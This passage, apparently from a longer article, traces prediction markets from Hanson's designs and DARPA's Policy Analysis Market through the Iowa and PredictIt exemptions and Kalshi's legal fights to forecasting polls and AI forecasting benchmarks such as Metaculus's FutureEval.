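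Random decisions would work for the same reason clinical trials do, since the choice would carry no information about the policy. But if one decision in 20 is random and only bets on those decisions count, a trader's expected profit falls to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be, and the government must sometimes reject the policy with the better market forecast. Conditional prices can show causal effects under rules like these, but the Iowa contracts of 2004 didn't have them.

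### The Policy Analysis Market

The U.S. government came close to trying a version of Hanson's idea. Hanson writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that an official at the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund work on prediction markets. In its May 2001 call for proposals, DARPA in effect asked researchers to show that a method that had worked elsewhere would work on defense problems. Two companies won contracts. One hired University of Iowa professors as subcontractors but had still not chosen its market topics when the program ended. The other, Net Exchange, which the Caltech economist John Ledyard had founded, worked with Hanson and designed the Policy Analysis Market.

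Traders were to forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in eight Middle Eastern countries, quarter by quarter. They could also trade on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighboring countries. In *The Policy Analysis Market*, Polk, Hanson and colleagues expected each trader to understand only a small part of the region and to think in conditional terms. An expert on Jordan, for example, might know how a long war in Iraq would affect the monarchy without knowing how long the war would last.

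With so many combinations, even the planned 10,000 traders would have been too few to keep every market active. In an early trial, a dozen students trading with real money made only about a dozen trades in several days. Hanson's solution was the market scoring rule. A computer always quotes a price for every contract and adjusts it by formula after each trade, so one person can trade without waiting for another. Traders earn money by moving the forecast closer to the truth, and a sponsor covers the cost, up to a limit known in advance. In the laboratory, six traders using this system set 255 separate prices in five minutes, enough for every combination of answers to eight yes-or-no questions, and the system was more accurate than the alternatives.

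The designers took from the Iowa markets some general evidence that small markets can forecast, but they did not adopt Iowa's way of trading. Iowa's double auction needs a buyer and a seller for each contract, which is hard to arrange for hundreds of combinations. Their method came from experimental economics at Caltech. Ledyard told Science News that laboratory experiments were a "wind tunnel" for market designs.

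On July 28, 2003, two senators accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense cancelled the program the next morning, about a month before 100 testers were due to start trading with $100 each. Hanson calls the accusation false and says nobody in Congress asked whether the designers could drop the offending parts. The accusation was exaggerated but had some basis. The planned contracts included one on total deaths from terrorism, and traders could nominate others on specific events, with the operators' approval. A sample screen on the project's website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a possible topic. The planned subsidy of $50,000 limited bets to a few tens of dollars, so nobody could have made much money from an attack.

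### Markets inside companies

Siemens Austria ran the first known prediction market inside a business. Tziralis and Tatsiopoulos trace it to Gerhard Ortner, who had worked on Austrian election markets before describing the Siemens trial in 1997. This is the clearest case of election markets like Iowa's leading to a company market. Employees traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Prices implied that it would certainly be late, although the firm's usual planning tools suggested that it could be on time. The client changed the deadline during the trial, which shows how hard it is to write a market contract on a project that managers and customers can alter.

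The market at Hewlett-Packard grew out of laboratory research. Kay-Yut Chen of the company designed it with Charles Plott, who had run experiments with Shyam Sunder to test whether markets pool scattered information. Employees traded contracts on future printer sales, and Hanson reports that the market beat the official forecast six times out of eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a market only as accurate as the official forecast would do at least that well about 14 percent of the time. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that both firms ran real-money markets with only 20 to 60 traders, and that both had to give employees contracts or match their deposits to get them to trade.

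In 2015, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published a larger study of markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials. Google had copied Iowa's design, including the bundles, but its employees traded with play money that could win them prizes. Ford's market, which forecast vehicle sales among other things, used an automated market maker of the type Hanson designed. The markets forecast more accurately than the companies' experts, with an average squared error as much as 25 percent lower. The clearest bias was optimism at Google, where traders overpriced outcomes that were good for the company. Pricing errors generally shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against them and less skilled traders left.

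Most such markets have nevertheless closed. In an interview with Richard Hanania, *Futarchy*, Hanson estimated that companies had run about 100 trials over several decades. He said that markets with enough support to attract traders were usually about as accurate as existing forecasts or more so, at modest cost. In his view, companies stop because the prices embarrass people. For example, a market may correctly predict that a project will be late after its manager has promised otherwise. Hanson sees large organizations as contests between coalitions, whose members agree to back one another's projects and do not want that support to depend on a price that changes every week.

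His account fits the Siemens case, where the price contradicted the official plan, but it comes from an advocate's experience and not from a survey of the firms. Siemens and Hewlett-Packard had trouble getting employees to trade, which suggests another explanation, that a company market needs continual effort and subsidy for an improvement managers may hardly notice. Hanson has also proposed markets that estimate a company's share price if its chief executive stays and if the executive leaves, so directors can compare the two. He told Hanania that no company had been interested enough to try conditional markets.

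## From a research exemption to Intrade, Kalshi and AI forecasting

Companies could run markets among their own employees, but anyone who took money from the American public for election contracts risked breaking gambling or commodities law. The Iowa founders avoided this risk in the early 1990s by getting a no-action letter, in which a regulator's staff say they will not recommend enforcement if the recipient meets certain conditions.

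### Permission for research

The regulator was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges. Until 1992 Iowa had run its American markets only within the state, and the state attorney general's office had assured the founders that they broke no Iowa law. For the 1992 presidential election the founders planned to admit traders across the country through about 20 universities, so George Neumann asked the CFTC whether federal law would apply. In their reply, CFTC staff described a market of fewer than 1,000 traders, mostly students and faculty, who could invest at most $500 and typically put in $25 or less. Four professors would run it without advertising. The staff would not recommend action against the professors for failing to register, mainly because the market had an academic purpose and they would earn nothing from it. The staff also repeated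 the founders' claim that earlier markets appeared to have forecast elections better than polls.

The permission expressed the view of one division, not of the whole commission. It offered no opinion on state law and could lapse if the facts changed. According to a CFTC notice of March 2026, a broader letter replaced it in June 1993. The new letter covered economic indicators as well as elections and allowed up to 2,000 traders per election (CFTC, 2014). But the CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* (2008) noted that staff had issued the 1993 letter without asserting jurisdiction. The letter let one university run its markets but did not settle the legal status of election contracts.

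In May 2008, 22 researchers called in the journal Science for a standing exemption for small markets run by non-profit research institutions, by government agencies, and by companies for their own staff. The group included the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, Robin Hanson and all three of the economists who founded the Iowa market. Morrow's *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets* (2026) reports that they suggested a limit of perhaps $2,000 a year per person, and contracts on any economically meaningful event but presumably not on sports. They also wanted Congress to establish that a no-action letter overrides state gambling laws, which Iowa's letter did not do. A separate group of petitioners asked the CFTC to at least make Iowa's status more general, in a comment that appears in Knowledge Problem's *Prediction Market Petitioners Urge CFTC to "First, Do No Harm"*. The CFTC collected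 comments but took no further action.

Only one other academic institution obtained such a letter. In August 2014, Victoria University of Wellington (2014) asked to run an American market "modelled after" Iowa's. That market became PredictIt, the best-documented case of a later public exchange copying Iowa. The university cited the Science article and argued that no research justified Iowa's limits on traders. It wrote that one person can influence the price too much in a thin market, and that a market that often beats the polls might beat them by more if it were larger. CFTC staff agreed to four changes, which let PredictIt have 5,000 traders in each contract, open its political markets fully to the public, advertise a little, and allow each trader to invest $850 per contract, roughly what $500 had been worth in 1992. PredictIt's *Innovative Political Prediction Market Launches Today* (2014)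 named Iowa's 1993 letter as the precedent.

The university was right to worry about thin markets, since a lone bidder later distorted Iowa's last recorded prices in August 2024. But raising the limit to $850 may not have been enough. Chougule, Pidot and Sia (2023), in *Coalition for Political Forecasting response to CFTC's request for public comments*, argue that PredictIt's limits stopped skilled traders from correcting irrational bets in 2020 that Donald Trump would remain president despite losing. On Betfair, a British exchange without such limits, the ten largest bets were on Joe Biden, and at least seven exceeded $400,000. The coalition campaigns for looser rules, and one election does not show that large bettors are usually right. But the argument fits the Iowa founders' theory, since marginal traders can hold a price steady only if they can afford to bet against other traders' mistakes.

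CFTC staff withdrew PredictIt's permission in 2022, but the market's supporters won a court order that kept it open. In 2025 the staff issued new terms that let an American nonprofit take over the market. In the amended letter, they noted the market's argument against the 5,000-trader limit and removed the limit. They also tied the investment limit to the federal limit on campaign contributions, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*.

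### Offshore and licensed exchanges

Commercial operators could not use an exemption that depended on unpaid professors. Tradesports and Intrade operated from Ireland, and Brookings' *When gambling is good* cites the absence of election contracts on American exchanges as a key reason Intrade was offshore. In November 2012 the CFTC sued the business for selling options to Americans outside a registered exchange. The case concerned contracts on things like gold prices and economic statistics, not elections. Intrade closed its American accounts, and in March 2013 it suspended all trading, citing possible financial irregularities.

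The other commercial route was a full exchange license. HedgeStreet became the first prediction market to obtain one, in February 2004. Its successor, Nadex, tried to list contracts on the 2012 elections, but the CFTC refused. When CFTC staff approved PredictIt two years later, they said it differed from Nadex because it would make no profit, its stakes were too small to threaten the integrity of elections, and it did not claim that its contracts could be used to hedge financial risk. A commercial exchange needs large stakes and has a strong incentive to claim that its contracts are useful for hedging, so Iowa's exemption was of little help as a precedent.

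Kalshi, a New York company, obtained its license in 2020 and later proposed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. Under the 2023 version, an individual could stake up to $125,000, or 250 times Iowa's limit. The law lets the CFTC prohibit event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar. The commission prohibited Kalshi's contracts on the grounds that betting on elections was gaming and was illegal in many states. Kalshi sued, arguing that the law refers to the event in the contract, not the act of trading on it. In September 2024 a federal judge agreed, reasoning that elections involve neither gaming nor illegal activity. Trading began that month, but an appeals court paused it within hours. It resumed in October when the court lifted the pause, and the CFTC dropped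 its appeal in 2025. Licensed exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025.

The legal dispute has since moved to sports contracts and to the states. In April 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia then urged the Supreme Court to take New Jersey's case, according to Tupikova (2026), in *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*. Vladeck (2026), in *Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, reports that by November 9 three appeals courts had split two to one on whether federal law exempts Kalshi from state gambling law, and three petitions were waiting at the Supreme Court. The CFTC now sides with Kalshi, and in late October it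 sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies.

Iowa's connection to Kalshi is much harder to establish than its connection to PredictIt. Morrow traces today's prediction markets to the Iowa founders' conversation in 1988 and writes that economists "helped inspire" the industry. But in the same article, Robert Forsythe talks only about how Iowa's own market began, saying that "as economists, the thing that came most naturally to us" was to run one. Kalshi's founders have said they got the idea from working in finance, where they saw people trade other assets as a roundabout way to bet on events. Neither account shows that Kalshi took its design or legal strategy from Iowa, though Iowa may still have helped indirectly, because its record made the idea respectable among economists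 and regulators.

Kalshi has also ignored most of the safeguards in the 2008 proposal. According to a research firm that Morrow cites, sports made up about 84 percent of Kalshi's trading volume, or $18.5 billion, over one month in 2026. Kalshi's own dashboard, which left out parlays (bets that combine several others), put the share at about half. Justin Wolfers, who signed the proposal, told CNN, "This is not the future any of us were hoping for." Two other signatories were less troubled. Hanson said he did not mind the sports betting and was more worried about a backlash. Eric Zitzewitz thought popular contracts bring in customers for more informative ones, such as those on corporate earnings.

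### Iowa and Kalshi before the 2026 midterms

The two exchanges offered similar contracts before the November 2026 congressional elections, which allowed a direct comparison between a small capped market and a large commercial one. Gruca and Rietz (2026), in *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, report that both favored the Democrats to win the House but differed on the Senate. Each exchange also ran a market on the combined result, and in both markets the most likely outcome had shifted from a Democratic House and Republican Senate to Democratic control of both chambers.

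One exchange favored a Republican Senate while its combined market favored the Democrats in both chambers, and these two forecasts are compatible. In a hypothetical example, traders see a 46 percent chance that Democrats win both chambers, a 42 percent chance of a Democratic House and Republican Senate, and a 12 percent chance that Republicans win both. Democratic control of both chambers is then the most likely single outcome, but Republicans have a 42 + 12 = 54 percent chance of winning the Senate.

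Gruca and Rietz also tested whether price changes on one exchange predicted the next day's changes on the other, and found that neither exchange consistently led. If Kalshi's much larger volume had brought in information that Iowa's traders lacked, Iowa's prices should have followed Kalshi's.

Gruca and Rietz then tested whether past price changes in each market predicted later ones. In an efficient market they should not, because traders would already have acted on the information. Iowa's prices showed no significant pattern, but Kalshi's sometimes showed momentum, with one rise tending to follow another. Gruca and Rietz suggest that Kalshi's size attracts large hedgers, speculators and trend-chasing traders, whom Iowa's investment limit keeps out. This counts against the view that higher limits always improve a market. However, the lack of a significant pattern in Iowa's prices is weaker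 evidence than the momentum at Kalshi, because a small market's noisy prices can hide modest patterns.

The election is poor evidence of which exchange forecast better, because they agreed on the House and their probabilities for the Senate can be checked against only one result.

### Forecasting without trading

Some of the most influential work after the Iowa markets did not use trading. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Barbara Mellers, Don Moore and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock had also signed the 2008 article in Science. During the tournament, the project tested whether a market was the best way to combine forecasts.

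Atanasov and others (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, describe the experiment. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned some to a market with a continuous double auction, like Iowa's, but with play money and a ranking by earnings. Others took part in prediction polls, in which they stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and could revise them at any time. The researchers ranked them by Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question, the version used in the tournament was:

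Brier score = 2(p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 2(0.8 − 1)² = 0.08 if the event happens and 2(0.8)² = 1.28 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the average further from 50 percent, the team polls were more accurate than the market. Their advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

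The last adjustment is needed because each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and sensibly stays closer to even odds than someone who knew all of it would. A common formula is:

adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast, and a is a number above 1 that researchers estimate from earlier questions. If a is 2, an average of 70 percent becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent. Rothschild's correction to election prices also moves them away from 50 percent.

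Erikson and Wlezien had found something similar with opinion polls, which were less accurate than Iowa's prices when taken as reported but more accurate after a statistical conversion. In both cases, a good formula could combine information at least as well as the market. The comparison somewhat favors the polls, because the researchers adjusted the forecasts but not the market price, and traders with real money at stake might have done better. The comparison also requires past questions to estimate the weights.

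Prediction polls have practical advantages too. A forecaster doesn't need to find someone to trade with, and organizers can see who is accurate and why. Teammates can share what they know, whereas a trader profits by keeping information secret until after buying. The project's commercial successor, Good Judgment Inc., sells forecasts from its most accurate participants, whom it calls superforecasters. Metaculus, a public forecasting site that opened in 2015, also collects probabilities from its users. Its main forecast, the Community Prediction, combines each user's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones.

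Manifold kept trading but uses play money. Anyone can write a question, and an automated market maker sets the prices, so Manifold is closer to Hanson's designs than to Iowa's. Play money also avoids most of the legal trouble that led Iowa to write to the CFTC, but it gives traders less incentive to correct a wrong price.

### Forecasts about AI and by AI

Questions about AI progress have the difficulty that Hanson saw in scientific disputes, since no official body announces the answer. One long-running Metaculus question asks when someone will first publicly announce a general AI system. Its rule requires a single system that can do four things:

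- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges can send it text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions when equipped with suitable robotic parts;
- score at least 75 percent on every subject and 90 percent on average in a well-known set of exam questions;
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark on the first attempt.

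This rule makes the question much easier to judge, but it also changes what people are forecasting. A system could transform research and still not qualify because nobody had tested it on the Ferrari task. Kalshi has listed contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking on a given date. These are easy to settle, but they don't forecast how capable the leading model will be.

The same platforms now test AI systems as forecasters. In *FutureEval*, Metaculus runs major models on a fixed prompt and holds tournaments for bots, which developers build by adding search and other tools to a model. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the questions for comparison. In spring 2025, 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, and the professionals answered 96 of them. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99. Typical questions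 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March 15.

The professionals' lead over a team of the best bots was 20 points per question in spring 2025 and had almost disappeared a year later. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points for questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two forecasts in points is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If one side gives the correct answer 50 percent, the other would lead by 20 points with a forecast of 61 percent and by 0.26 points with 50.13 percent. Each season has only about a hundred shared questions, so a tie could still hide a modest advantage for either side.

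Other comparisons were less favorable to the bots at first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes Metaculus results up to May 2026 in which AI was approaching the Community Prediction but was still far behind the professionals. Much of the difference may come from what each test measured, because a team of ten bots benefits from averaging, as a human crowd does, while a single model on a fixed prompt does not. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best model on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

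Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus calls its most popular tournament for humans. In the three cups from summer 2025 to spring 2026, the bots that *AI forecasting in 2026* follows finished 37th, 23rd and 33rd, each time among more than 500 entrants. Those ranks overstate how well the bots did, because many human entrants answered only some of the questions. Among participants who answered more than three-quarters of them, the same bots finished in the middle or lower. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that no AI had won the cup before.
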